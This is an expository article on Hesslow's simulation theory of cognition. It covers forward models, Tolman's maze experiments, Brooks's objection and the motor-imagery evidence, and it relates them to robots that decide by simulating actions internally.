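# The simulation theory of cognition and robots that decide by internal simulation

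## What it means to try out an action internally

The simulation theory of cognition is the work of Germund Hesslow, a neuroscientist at Lund University in Sweden, who has published versions of it since 1994. In *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, Hesslow (2012) summarizes it as the proposal that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. A person who thinks about an action starts it in the brain but suppresses it before any muscle moves. The brain itself then produces something like the sights and feelings that the finished action would have produced. These perceptions can set off another suppressed action, which brings further perceptions. Roboticists have taken up the idea, or at least cited it, in building machines that run through several possible actions in an internal model and then carry out one.

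A delivery robot, for example, might stop at a T-junction in a hospital where a trolley blocks the left corridor, the shorter way to the ward. Before the robot moves, its program predicts where it would be some seconds after turning left and where it would be after turning right. In the first prediction the trolley blocks the robot, and in the second the robot reaches the ward door. The program compares the two, chooses to turn right, and only then sends a command to the motors. Without this step, the robot might turn left, meet the trolley and have to back out.

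While the robot's program computes its predictions, it runs offline, neither acting on the world nor depending on current sensor input. Once the robot drives off and steers by its sensors, it is online. The left turn is a covert action, one that an agent prepares internally but does not carry out. The term fits people better than robots, because a covert action in a person engages much of the brain's motor system, while in a robot it may be only a number that the program never sends to the motors. The program gets its predictions by running an internal model, which is anything inside an agent that can run to predict what the world, the agent's own body or another agent will do.

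### Forward models, inverse models and rollouts

The commonest kind of internal model is a forward model. It takes the present state and an action and returns the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x(t) is the state at time t, for instance the robot's position and heading, u(t) is the command to the motors, and f is the forward model. An inverse model answers the opposite question, namely which command to give in a certain state:

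u(t) = g(x(t))

The inverse model g, which engineers also call a controller, often takes a goal as a second input. It is called "inverse" because the body turns a command into a state, while a good controller turns a desired state into the command that makes the body reach it.

*Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen* (2016), a study of a robot that learned routes through a simulated apartment from human demonstrations, shows how the pair works in both modes. Online, the inverse model receives a real sensor reading and issues a command, the robot moves, and the sensors produce a new reading. The forward model predicts that new reading, and the robot uses the difference between the predicted and actual readings, called the prediction error, to improve both models. Offline, the robot does not send the command to its motors. The inverse model receives the forward model's prediction instead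 of a sensor reading and issues the next command, and the forward model then predicts the result of that command.

A small calculation shows the loop turning. Let x be the distance in metres that the robot has gone down the left corridor and u the length of its next step, so that f(x, u) = x + u. Let g return a step of 0.5 unless that step would hit something, in which case it returns 0. The trolley stands at 1.2 metres. (Strictly, the trolley's position is part of the state as well; the notation omits it because it does not change.)

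x(0) = 0, so u(0) = g(0) = 0.5

x(1) = f(0, 0.5) = 0.5, so u(1) = g(0.5) = 0.5

x(2) = f(0.5, 0.5) = 1.0, so u(2) = g(1.0) = 0

From here on, every prediction is the same, with the robot standing a metre down the corridor. A chain like this, where each prediction starts from the previously predicted state, is called a rollout. *Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen* recounts that David Rumelhart and colleagues described the same loop for neural networks in 1986. One network produces actions, a second predicts how they change the world, and the predicted inputs replace the real ones.

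By default, the loop produces only one chain, the one that the robot would have followed anyway. To compare left with right, the program has to impose the first action in each rollout and let the inverse model choose the rest. It could also try both options at every later step, but ten steps with two options each make 1,024 rollouts. Errors also accumulate because nothing corrects them offline. A forward model that overestimates each step by two centimetres is off by twenty centimetres after ten steps, and the error can grow faster if a wrong predicted state leads the inverse model to a wrong command.

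### From Hume to Popperian creatures

The theory's two halves, that imagining is weak perceiving and that thinking is held-back acting, are much older than computers. Hesslow traces the first to David Hume, who suggested in the eighteenth century that sensory activity can arise without input from the sense organs. By 1890, William James could write that imagination was commonly held to be a milder degree of the process at work in perception. Hesslow traces the second to the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain, who in 1868 described thinking as "restrained speaking or acting". Bain also wrote that we associate our actions with the effects we see and feel follow from them, which is close to the modern idea of a forward model.

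Some behaviourists later took the idea of restrained action literally. John B. Watson, for example, located thinking in habits of the larynx. But in a 1947 experiment, paralysing the muscles with the drug curare had no observable effect on thinking. This result counts against theories in which thought requires muscle movement, but not against Hesslow's, in which the brain interrupts the action before the muscles are involved.

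In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) asked how an engineer can know that a bridge will bear a train without building it first. He divided the process into three stages: translating outside events into symbols, working on the symbols to reach other symbols, and translating these back into outside events. Craik pointed out that machines already did this. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations so that its output rose and fell as the tide would. For Craik, something was a model if it worked like the thing it represented, even if it looked nothing like it. On Craik's account, an animal or person with a "small-scale model" in its head of the outside world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise.

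Craik offered this as a hypothesis and called the evidence from anatomy and electrophysiology scanty. He also recognized that a working model is an analogy, so it is bound to break down at some point, either by showing properties that the real process lacks or by lacking properties that the real process has. Roboticists now call this problem the reality gap, meaning the difference between what a simulator predicts and what happens on the real robot.

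Craik thought that animals, too, benefit from representing danger before it comes, because the alternative is repeated bitter experience. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this idea into a hierarchy of creatures in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018) retells it for engineers. At the lowest level, Darwinian creatures cannot adapt as individuals and change only through mutation and selection. A smaller group, Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also try actions out in the world and repeat the ones that succeed, but a failed action can kill them. A still smaller group, Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, test possible actions in an internal model and discard the bad ones before trying them for real. In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures*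 (2014), Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, described a small wheeled robot that simulates its next possible actions as an artificial Popperian creature.

In Dennett's scheme, calling a creature Popperian means that it tries out actions internally, but specifies very little about how. The scheme covers Craik's symbols, Hesslow's suppressed movements and a software simulator on a laptop equally well. So the fact that a robot is Popperian is no evidence that it works as a brain does.

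### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, thought that robots could do without most of this machinery. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that the world is its own best model. A stored model goes out of date, leaves things out and takes computing time, so a robot should sense the world often and respond directly. This works at the junction if the robot can see the trolley from where it stands, because a rule against entering obstructed corridors is then enough and no rollout is necessary.

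When a trolley is round a bend, a robot's sensors cannot detect it. A robot that remembers the trolley from an earlier trip can use that memory only if something inside it connects "turn left" with "end up behind the trolley". Animals face a version of this problem all the time, because nerve signals are slow. As *Prospection in cognition* points out, an event may be over before the feedback about it arrives, and an agent that cannot rely on feedback has to anticipate. Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, discusses an experiment by Daniel Wolpert and colleagues in which people moved a hand that they could not see and then judged where it was. They overestimated how far it had gone, and the error grew with the duration of the movement up to about a second, then shrank. The result supports the case for internal prediction. Wolpert's explanation is that the early estimate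 rests on prediction alone, so its error compounds until feedback from the arm begins to correct it.

Planning is hard for a robot that only reacts. Suppose an agent knows a path from A to B and another from C to D, and the two cross. At A, it cannot sense that D is reachable. But it can simulate following the first path to the crossing and continuing along the second, and so find a route it has never taken. The title of *Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen* refers to a household example of this. Frequent sensing is enough when mistakes do little harm, but a robot at the top of a staircase cannot safely learn about falling by trying it.

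How much these cases count against Brooks depends on how strictly one reads him. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of the debate, reproduces a later passage in which he complained that critics often took him to advocate no representation at all. It also quotes his description of what traditional artificial intelligence expected, which was an objective model of the world with separate objects that the system identifies and tracks over time. One can reject that and still allow a robot a modest forward model. The remaining objection is that a robot that simulates should do better than one that looks and reacts, by enough to justify the extra computing.

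### Four theories that share a word

"Simulation" refers to several claims in this literature, and writers on robots often cite them together. *Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen* identifies two ideas that most of them share. One is reactivation, in which the brain reuses its sensory and motor areas when there is nothing to sense or do. The other is prediction, in which a covert action can evoke its likely sensory result. A robot can have prediction with hardly anything that corresponds to reactivation.

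Hesslow's theory rests on three assumptions: the brain can prepare an action and suppress it, it can produce perceptions internally, and the first can lead to the second. Hesslow insists that the brain's ordinary machinery for moving and perceiving does the simulating, with no separate simulator. He explains the link by association, in which a prepared action calls up the perception that has usually followed it. He avoids the term "internal model". He grants that a pattern of synaptic weights that gives the right outputs might deserve the name, but thinks the term suggests more explanation than it provides. Roboticists who describe their forward models as implementations of Hesslow's theory are therefore using their own vocabulary.

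Rick Grush, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, starts from control engineering and does posit a separate part, the emulator, which is his word for a forward model. During movement it receives a copy of each motor command and predicts the feedback, and the brain blends this prediction with what the senses report. For a single quantity the blend looks like this:

estimate = prediction + K × (sensor reading − prediction)

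The weight K, called the Kalman gain, is high when the senses are reliable and low when the prediction is reliable. At K = 1 the estimate is whatever the sensors report, which is roughly the approach Brooks favors. At K = 0 the senses have no influence, and if the brain also stops the commands from reaching the muscles, the emulator runs offline and produces imagery.

Grush argues that motor activity cannot produce an image of movement without an emulator, because a plan to move an arm and the feeling of an arm moving are different kinds of signal and something has to convert one into the other. He compares his theory to a pilot in a flight simulator, and the rival view to a pilot who waves her hands and feet with no simulator attached. He is criticizing researchers such as Marc Jeannerod, who described motor imagery as a subliminal activation of the motor system. The criticism applies less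 to Hesslow, whose third assumption provides for the conversion, but Grush and Hesslow still disagree over whether a dedicated circuit performs it.

To explain concepts, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed in *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999) that people store fragments of perceptual experience and later partially reactivate them in the same sensory and motor areas of the brain. Someone who has walked round a car, looked under the bonnet and pressed the pedal has fragments that combine into what Barsalou calls a simulator, which can produce any number of sketchy simulations of cars. For Barsalou, having the concept of a car means having that simulator. He is not mainly concerned with choosing between actions, and by "simulator" he means a body of knowledge in long-term memory, where a roboticist would mean a piece of software.

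The simulation theory of mind is about how we understand other people. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* explains it with a game of chess. To predict my opponent's move, I imagine myself in her place, use her beliefs and goals in my own decision-making, and attribute the resulting decision to her. According to the rival view, theory-theory, I apply rules about how minds work. Hesslow treats the simulation theory of mind as separate from his own idea, though he expects the mechanism he describes to be at work when we understand others. The robot at the junction can ignore other people's minds while the trolley stands still, but if a nurse is pushing it, the robot has to predict what the nurse will do in order to predict the result of a left turn.

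## Hesslow's theory: three assumptions and what they are meant to explain

Psychologists have usually attributed thinking only to humans, or to humans and other higher primates, yet nobody has found a part of the brain that specializes in it. Some areas, such as the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, have grown during evolution, but they do not seem to contain radically new kinds of circuit. Hesslow therefore proposes that the parts of the brain that move the body and perceive the world also do the thinking, or at least some very important kinds of it. His proposal rests on three assumptions about what those parts can do.

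### Simulated behaviour, simulated perception, anticipation

Simulation of behaviour means that the brain can begin an action without finishing it. Actions are hierarchical. Making a sandwich includes slicing the bread, and slicing includes many small movements, down to the contraction of single muscle cells. The frontal lobes are arranged in a similar order, with areas near the front sending the most global commands, premotor areas behind them organizing the movements, and the primary motor cortex, farther back, signalling particular muscles. In a simulated action, the signals start at the front as usual, but something interrupts them before they cause a movement. In the lecture slides *Internal Simulation as a Key to Cognitive Function*, Hesslow (2012) compares this to having the radio on with the volume turned down.

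Simulation of perception means that other parts of the brain can activate the sensory cortex in much the same way as the eyes, ears or skin do. Seeing a tree can lead me to name it, point at it, walk towards it or draw it. Sensory activity that starts inside the brain can set off the same responses, and Hesslow argues that "seeing" a tree in imagination need involve nothing more. He denies that the brain creates an image or representation of anything.

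Anticipation connects the two. When an action has regularly led to a certain perception, the brain associates them, so that preparing the action is enough to call up the perception. Perceptions can also call up other perceptions. For example, after someone has repeatedly seen a word together with a sound, seeing the word activates the auditory cortex. Hesslow concentrates on actions because so much of what we perceive depends on what we have just done. He admits that there is little direct evidence for anticipation, whereas brain imaging and behavioural experiments support the other two assumptions much more firmly.

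### The chain, step by step

Hesslow writes capital letters for what happens outside the brain and small letters for what happens inside it. S1 is a situation, s1 the sensory activity it causes, r1 the preparation of a response, and R1 the response itself. Ordinary behaviour then runs like this:

S1 → s1 → r1 → R1 → S2 → s2 → r2 → R2

The response R1 changes the situation to S2, which causes new sensory activity s2, and so on. If R1 in situation S1 regularly leads to S2, the brain learns the regularity. From then on, r1 in the presence of s1 elicits s2 directly, and the route through the outside world becomes unnecessary:

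S1 → s1 → r1 → s2 → r2 → s3 → …

Suppose a woman at her desk sees that her cup is empty (s1), which makes her prepare to go to the kitchen (r1). She stays in her chair, but the preparation calls up the sight of the kitchen (s2). This makes her prepare to open the cupboard (r2), which calls up the sight of an empty coffee tin (s3), and she writes "coffee" on her shopping list. In principle such a chain can go on indefinitely unless something outside, like a ringing phone, interrupts it. Talking to oneself works in the same way if preparing a sentence activates the auditory areas, because the speaker can then "hear" the sentence and answer it.

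The presence of s1 matters when r1 calls up s2, because the same action can have different results. Standing up and walking through the door takes her to the kitchen from her desk, but to a corridor from her dentist's waiting room. So the brain has to link the situation and the action together to a result, rather than the action alone.

The woman did not imagine each step across the hall, and the theory does not require it. In some accounts of motor control, the brain predicts from a copy of the final command to the muscles, but Hesslow insists that every stage of preparation can call up perceptions, including the early and very general ones. In his example, someone can imagine going to Paris and see the Eiffel Tower at once, without imagining packing or boarding a train. This keeps chains of thought short. Simulating the whole journey at the level of muscles would require an enormous number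 of predictions, each of which could go wrong.

Associations usually form between things that happen close together, but the decision to go to Paris comes hours before the sight of the tower. Hesslow does not explain how the brain learns to link the two despite this delay, but another part of his theory suggests an answer. He holds that actions can last, as when someone keeps walking or holding a cup. If the general command "go to Paris" stays active throughout the journey, the association can form on arrival. People who have never been to Paris can also picture the tower, but their association must come from photographs and words.

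### Nobody watches

If we think in pictures, this raises the question of who looks at them. Philosophers call this imagined person inside the head a homunculus. Appealing to a homunculus doesn't explain thinking, because it would need a mind of its own. Hesslow accuses mainstream cognitive science of reintroducing the homunculus under other names whenever it appeals to representations, stored information or internal models of the world.

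In Hesslow's theory, emotion guides the choice of action, since the theory cannot rely on an inner judge. A predicted perception triggers the emotional response that the animal has learned to the real thing. Fear suppresses the action that the brain is preparing, and a pleasant response favours it. The simulation doesn't need an inner agent to start it either, because the stimuli that trigger ordinary behaviour also trigger the early stages of it.

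Such an animal prepares whichever action the situation happens to elicit and carries it out unless the predicted result is unpleasant. Because it does not compare its options side by side, it may settle for a tolerable action and never consider a better one. *Hippocampal-entorhinal cognitive maps and cortical motor system represent action plans* points to a related gap in current computational models of action, which specify how the brain controls an action by its predicted outcome but not how it finds the right plan among the many in memory. Someone facing an unfamiliar ticket machine in a foreign underground station has to find such a plan. In Hesslow's theory, association with the present situation narrows the options, but he gives no method for searching those that remain.

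### Tolman and Gleitman's rats

Hesslow's favourite test case is an experiment that at first seems to support a more elaborate explanation. In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists held that animals learn only connections between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favoured analogy, a telephone switchboard connecting incoming sensory signals to outgoing movements. Edward Tolman instead thought that animals learn what leads to what, and that rats have a "cognitive map" of a maze.

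In 1949 Tolman and Henry Gleitman let rats learn a T-shaped maze with a dark box at the end of the left arm and a light box at the end of the right. Both boxes contained food. The experimenters then put the rats in a separate dark chamber that resembled the left box and gave them electric shocks. According to Hesslow, when the rats were returned to the maze, they went directly to the light box. The switchboard view cannot explain this, because no rat had ever received a shock for turning left, and left turns had led to as much food as right turns.

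According to the cognitive-map explanation, the rat has something like a picture of the maze, finds the dark box on it and infers that the left arm leads to danger. Hesslow thinks associations are enough to explain the rat's choice. At the junction, the rat sometimes starts preparing to turn left. This calls up the sight of the dark box, which the rat has learned to fear, and the fear stops the turn. When the rat prepares to turn right, it anticipates the light box, feels no fear and completes the turn.

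Hesslow describes the rats as exploring the maze freely, but Croake (1963) reports that Tolman and Gleitman ran the rats in separate trials and took each one out once it had eaten. Croake's master's thesis, *The Effect of Unrewarded Exploration Upon Maze Learning in Rats*, reviews such experiments. Food was on both sides, so it cannot explain why the rats later preferred one, but repeated runs to each box are good conditions for forming the associations that Hesslow needs. Croake also describes Strain's experiment without food, in which rats explored a row of six compartments and then received shocks in a copy of one of the end boxes. When the rats were put back in the row, 53 of 80 moved away from the end that matched the shock box, a significant majority but, in Croake's view, not a striking one. The rats that did head towards that end tended to turn round before they reached it. They behaved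 as if they expected what lay ahead, but a mental map could explain this as well as an association could.

We can distinguish the explanations by looking at journeys that only one of them allows. A map that shows the way from A to B also shows the way from B to A, while associations cover only the direction the animal has travelled. Hesslow cites evidence that people can learn a route in one direction and be unable to follow it in the other. He also cites a study in which student nurses had formed no overall map of a complicated hospital after two years there, but still found their way quite effectively.

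A map should also allow shortcuts. In 1946 Tolman and colleagues trained rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked that path and opened 18 new ones arranged in a fan. Of 53 rats, 19 chose the one that led towards the food, and the result became a classic argument for maps. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed all 13 published studies with this kind of maze, which describe 47 experiments on rats, monkeys and people. The subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of the experiments. In 32 per cent they favoured paths next to the one they had learned, which Duvelle and Grieves take as a sign of habit or associative learning. This weakens the case for maps but does little to support simulation, because a rat that picks the path most like its old one may not be anticipating anything.

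Tolman may also have been closer to Hesslow than the word "map" suggests. Matsui and Yanagawa (2026) argue in *Ambivalent Tolman* that he never settled whether his concepts referred to representations inside the animal. In one of Tolman's examples, we perceive a chair as something that will lead to rest if we sit on it. This links a situation and an action to a result, which is what Hesslow calls anticipation.

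Researchers on animal learning have since arrived at a very similar mechanism. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) describes a model in which a stimulus weakly activates a response, which brings its outcome to mind. If the animal values the outcome, a feedback signal adds to the weak activation and releases the action. If not, the signal blocks it. The paper also reports an experiment in which rats learned to perform one action for one kind of food and then a second action for another, always in that order. After the rats had stopped responding, a free portion of the first food revived the second action. Making that food less attractive did not weaken the effect, so the food was working as a cue. Hesslow's chain needs perceptions to prompt the next response in the same way, although the perception in this experiment was real, not simulated. The main difference between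 the theories is that Balleine and Dezfouli give habits, outcomes and values separate memory systems.

### Memory without a store, and thought without new organs

If imagining an action calls up what one would see, remembering may be the same process. On Hesslow's account, we recall what a place looks like by covertly going there and looking around. Recalling the Eiffel Tower and imagining a visit to it use the same sensory activity, and they differ mainly in the behaviour that elicits it. If so, the frontal lobes, where actions begin, should help to retrieve memories, and remembering should resemble imagining in the brain. Hesslow considers both predictions amply confirmed.

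Hesslow treats working memory, which holds something in mind for a few seconds, as a prolonged action. In a standard test, a monkey watches someone put food in one of two wells and cover both with identical cards. A screen comes down for several seconds, and then the monkey chooses a well. According to Hesslow, the monkey starts preparing to lift the right card as soon as it sees the food disappear, and keeps preparing while the screen is down. As long as it does so, anticipation keeps the sight of the food active in its sensory cortex, so it doesn't need to keep the location in a temporary store in its prefrontal cortex, as many researchers think it does. In his lecture slides, Hesslow adds that working memory should then use the same circuits as long-term memory and depend on the sense and features involved.

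This explanation suits the test well because the monkey knows from the start what it will have to do. It would be harder to apply if the experimenter revealed only after the delay whether the monkey should lift the card, push a lever or look away. A defender could answer that the monkey keeps up a more general action, such as attending to the place, but that action would explain little beyond the fact that the monkey remembers.

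Hesslow's argument from evolution also rests on the theory's economy. Rats, cows, monkeys and humans share the same basic brain structures, which evolved to help animals move about and find food, shelter and mates. If thinking consists of actions that are started but not carried out and perceptions that the brain generates itself, evolution did not have to add an organ for it. The theory also makes sense of the otherwise odd finding that the cerebellum and the basal ganglia, long regarded as parts of the motor system, are active during purely mental puzzles. A covert movement needs timing and coordination just as an overt one does.

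To explain why humans plan careers and cows do not, Hesslow points to differences of degree in the speed, precision and capacity of their associations, and in what motivates each species to learn. He may be right, but he doesn't estimate how much more speed or capacity such planning would take. His explanation is simpler than one that requires new organs, but that is a reason to prefer it only if the older organs can support this kind of planning.

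### Are the associations a model after all?

In the notation for forward models, anticipation looks like this:

s2 = f(s1, r1)

Hesslow's associations therefore do the same job as a forward model, and his concession about synaptic weights comes close to admitting this. He still objects to the word "model", comparing it to the "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep, that a doctor in Molière's play uses to explain why opium makes people sleepy. Association at least describes how the ability to predict arises.

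Little of the dispute concerns mechanism, as a robot that Hesslow discusses shows. In 1990 Ron Chrisley showed how a robot with a neural network could learn to predict what it would sense if it moved in a particular way. Chrisley called the result a cognitive map, while Hesslow describes the same network as a set of predictive associations and considers "map" a metaphor.

Recent mathematical results make it even harder to leave models out of the theory. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents that pursue goals in an environment where the next state depends only on the present state and the action. It proves that if an agent performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of goals, its choices alone contain an accurate predictive model of that environment. One can recover the model by giving the agent many goals and recording its choices. In the original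 theorem, the bound on the recovered model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how many steps ahead the goals require the agent to plan, so quadrupling n halves the bound. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents, to agents that choose partly at random, and to environments that the agent can observe only in part.

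These theorems imply that any agent that is flexible enough must contain the information that a model contains, whether or not its designer or a psychologist would call it a model. But no one has shown that a rat meets the theorems' conditions. The theorems also don't establish whether an agent ever runs its model forward, step by step, before it acts, as Hesslow claims people do.

"Associations, not models" now amounts only to a claim that the brain has no separate circuit for prediction, and a warning against positing inner pictures with inner spectators. The distinction that matters for behaviour is between "model-free" and "model-based" agents, and it comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. A model-free agent remembers only how much reward each action tends to bring in the long run, while a model-based agent predicts which state an action will lead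 to. A model-free rat would have left the shock chamber with its favourable estimate of the left turn unchanged, and would have turned left as readily as before. Hesslow's rat predicts the dark box, so it is model-based by this standard.

### How old associations make new sequences

People can imagine things they have never done, even though associations come from experience. This is partly because an animal can link associations it learned on different days, like the agent that joins two crossing paths into a new route. An animal that knows five places, with three possible movements in each, has only fifteen associations to learn. From any one place it can chain them into 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different sequences of ten movements, very few of which it will have tried.

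Chaining can link familiar situations in new orders, but it cannot by itself produce a new situation. Hesslow says that he can imagine flying an aeroplane because he has sat in front of instrument panels, pulled levers and looked out of aeroplane windows. His brain has to combine the panel, the lever and the view into one scene and predict that pulling the lever will tilt the horizon. No stored association contains that prediction, so the brain has to generalize, applying what it learned in one situation to a similar one. Neural networks do this to some extent, and how well they do it depends on which features they treat as similar. Hesslow's term "building blocks" names this task but does not explain how the brain does it.

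### What would count against the theory

Grush proposes that the brain has an emulator, a circuit dedicated to prediction. If Grush is right, some injury should destroy the ability to simulate but leave movement and perception intact. Finding a patient with such an injury would not quite refute Hesslow's theory, because he could attribute the loss to damage in the fibres between the frontal lobes and the sensory cortex. A patient who had lost the sensory areas for vision but still imagined sights normally would be stronger evidence against the theory, which holds that no other part of the brain can produce visual imagery.

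Experiments on rats already give some reason to doubt the anticipation assumption. Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*, trained 24 rats to find chocolate pellets in one arm of a T-maze, always from the same starting point. They then started the rats from the opposite side, so that the familiar turn led away from where the food had been. After a meal of ordinary food, 14 rats went to the old place and 10 repeated the old turn. After an hour of unlimited chocolate pellets, only 6 of the same rats went to the old place and 18 repeated the turn. The maze contained no food during these tests, so the rats could not have learned from the result.

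If preparing an action calls up its usual result, then preparing the turn should have called up the pellets, and rats full of pellets should have been less inclined to turn. Yet the pellets' value seems not to have affected the turn. It did affect whether rats went to the place, a behaviour psychologists usually attribute to a map. The numbers are small, and the 14 to 10 split could easily be chance, but the shift between the two tests was statistically significant. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that habits are fast and may be over before an animal has time to consider the outcome, which suggests a possible defence of Hesslow's theory. The theory would then apply to hesitant actions and not to practised ones. That limit is reasonable if hesitation can be measured separately from the result it is supposed to explain.

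Much of the theory is harder to test than this. If a person has a vivid image while the premotor areas are quiet, Hesslow can say that the covert action was very abstract and began further forward in the brain, or that one perception called up another without any action. Both replies are consistent with his assumptions. An experiment can count against the theory only if its defenders say beforehand which action should produce which image, and where in the brain that action should begin.

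## What experiments on people and animals show

### How long an imagined walk takes

If people imagine an action by starting it and holding it back, the imagined action should take about as long as the real one. *The timing of mentally represented actions* (Decety et al., 1989) tested this on people selected for good visual imagery. The participants looked at a target 5, 10 or 15 metres away, then either walked to it without seeing or imagined walking there. Both took almost exactly the same time. But when the participants carried a 25-kilogram weight on their shoulders, their imagined walks took about 30 per cent longer, while their real walks took as long as before.

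The result with the weight is hard to explain if an imagined walk is a real one without the muscle movement, because the same commands should take the same time. Perhaps the brain prepares a more forceful command for a loaded body, and people who get no feedback from their legs mistake the extra effort for extra time. But the participants may also have believed that the weight would slow them down. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist at Rutgers University, argued that such beliefs, which he called tacit knowledge, explain most results of this kind. Someone who knows roughly how long it takes to walk ten metres can wait that long before reporting their arrival, without simulating the walk.

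Pointing movements allow a stricter test. Fitts' law, a regularity that holds for many kinds of movement, predicts how long it takes to hit a target:

time = a + b × log₂(2A / W)

Here A is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b depend on the person and the tool. If the target is 16 centimetres away and 2 centimetres wide, the logarithm is 4. Halving the width raises it to 5, which adds b to the time. *One size Fitts' all* (Czilczer, Sachse and Dahm, 2026) reports that imagined pointing follows the same law. Hardly anyone could state the law, but people might still know it tacitly and use it to estimate the time without simulating the movement. Children with developmental coordination disorder, a condition that makes movement clumsy, provide better evidence of simulation. Their real pointing followed the law, but their imagined pointing did not. If people merely estimated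 the time from the look of the target, the disorder should have made little difference.

Outside such tasks, imagined and actual durations match less well. People tend to imagine short tasks too slowly and long ones too fast, and they slow down when they imagine something complex. In a study of springboard divers, those of intermediate skill timed complex dives less accurately in imagination than experts or novices did. The experts may have run through the dive automatically, while the novices may not have known enough to imagine the difficult parts. If so, the novices' timing was more accurate than the intermediate divers' because their simulation left more out, and a correct duration is weak evidence that a simulation is faithful.

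### Commands that do not reach the muscles

Hesslow predicts that imagining a movement activates the areas that prepare it, but not necessarily the primary motor cortex. In a 1977 study that Hesslow cites, activity in the front parts of the frontal lobes rose both when people moved a hand and when they imagined moving it, while activity in the primary motor cortex rose only when they actually moved it. In a later study, pianists used the same frontal and parietal areas whether they played a piece or imagined playing it.

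Larger comparisons show less overlap. *Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory* (Van Caenegem, Moreno-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) combined 697 papers to map where brain activity consistently occurred during imagined movement, real movement and working-memory tasks. Real movement recruited 28 per cent of the brain volume that motor imagery recruited, and working memory recruited 60 per cent. Much of this difference arose because the working-memory map was about two and a half times as large as the movement map. When the researchers trimmed all three maps to the same size, the overlap with imagery was 32 per cent for real movement and 36 per cent for working memory. In the untrimmed maps, real movement recruited half of the ventral (lower) premotor region that imagery used, but less than a tenth of the dorsal (upper) one.

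These figures count against Jeannerod's view that an imagined action is a real one that isn't carried out. They are less of a problem for Hesslow, who treats working memory as a prolonged covert action and so should expect it to share brain areas with motor imagery. But if his theory fits overlap with both movement and working memory, neither is strong evidence for it. Two tasks can also use the same area for different purposes.

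A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex can make a muscle twitch. In a 1999 experiment, a weaker pulse was enough when people imagined the movement. Hesslow takes this as a sign that imagery slightly activates even the last stage of the motor system. Van Caenegem and colleagues point out that premotor areas also contribute to the pathway from the brain to the spinal cord, so this effect may originate there.

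They also describe recordings from inside the motor cortex, made while people imagined moving a wrist. The cortex was active, but in a pattern that had no effect on the muscles. As a simplified example, suppose a muscle responds to the summed activity of two neurons. If one neuron fires ten more times per second and the other ten fewer, the sum stays the same and the muscle stays still. In the recordings, some activity occurred in both imagined and real movement, some only in real movement, and some only in imagery. The activity that occurred only in imagery still changed over time as activity does during real movement. This supports the idea that the brain simulates an action without carrying it out. The recordings fit less well with Hesslow's claim that something interrupts the signals before they activate the primary motor cortex, or with his comparison to a radio with the volume turned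 down.

If imagining a movement involves suppressed motor commands, people whose suppression is damaged should make the movements they imagine. This seems to have happened to CW, a patient with damage to both parietal lobes. *The man who executed “imagined” movements* (Schwoebel, Boronat and Coslett, 2002) reports that when CW was asked to imagine moving his hands, he moved them without noticing. With his left hand, these movements were more accurate than the ones he made on purpose. The paper suggests that deliberate movement depends on comparing predicted with actual sensations, and that CW could no longer do this properly. His predictions for the left hand still seemed intact, so he could imagine its movements well.

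Hesslow calls the case striking, and it is hard to explain if imagining a movement only involves knowing facts about it. But Schwoebel and colleagues explain the case with a forward model, which fits Grush's theory at least as well as Hesslow's. CW is also a single patient, and his right hand showed no such advantage.

### Why counting slows imagined movements

Scott Glover of Royal Holloway, University of London, helped develop the motor-cognitive model, which holds that imagined and real actions share the same planning but differ once the action begins. Without the sight and feel of a real movement, a person imagining one has to construct and monitor it consciously, which takes up general mental resources that arithmetic and conversation also need. The model therefore predicts that distraction will slow imagined movements more than real ones.

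Glover, Bibby and Tuomi (2020), in *Executive functions in motor imagery*, tested this in three experiments with 32 students each. Half of the students picked up a disc four centimetres wide and put it into a tube that was only slightly wider. The other half kept their right hand still and imagined doing so. Everyone pressed a key with the left hand at the beginning and the end. Extra tasks lengthened the movements by these average amounts:

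| Extra task | Imagined movement | Real movement |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the key a third time, on grasping the disc | 1,548 ms | 7 ms |
| Repeating a number aloud | 883 ms | 97 ms |
| Saying words that begin with a given letter | 1,421 ms | 397 ms |
| Counting backwards in threes | 2,217 ms | 324 ms |

Counting backwards made the imagined reach for the disc take 88 per cent longer and the real one 29 per cent longer, so the fact that the imagined movements were slower to begin with does not account for the difference. In another study, magnetic stimulation that disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex slowed imagined movements and mental arithmetic, but not real movements.

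A real action and an imagined one therefore cannot use exactly the same processes. Hesslow could reply that his theory doesn't require them to. In a real movement, the world supplies the next perception, so a person's hand still reaches the disc even if counting distracts them. In a simulated movement, the brain has to produce that perception itself. This reply is reasonable, but the motor-cognitive model predicted the slowing, while Hesslow's theory accommodates it afterwards. The model also has a difficulty. As *Imagining the way forward* (2022) notes, it implies that unfamiliar actions take more mental effort to imagine than practised ones, yet the novice divers kept better time than the intermediates. Its defenders would have to say that the novices were imagining a simpler dive.

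### Activity in the visual cortex

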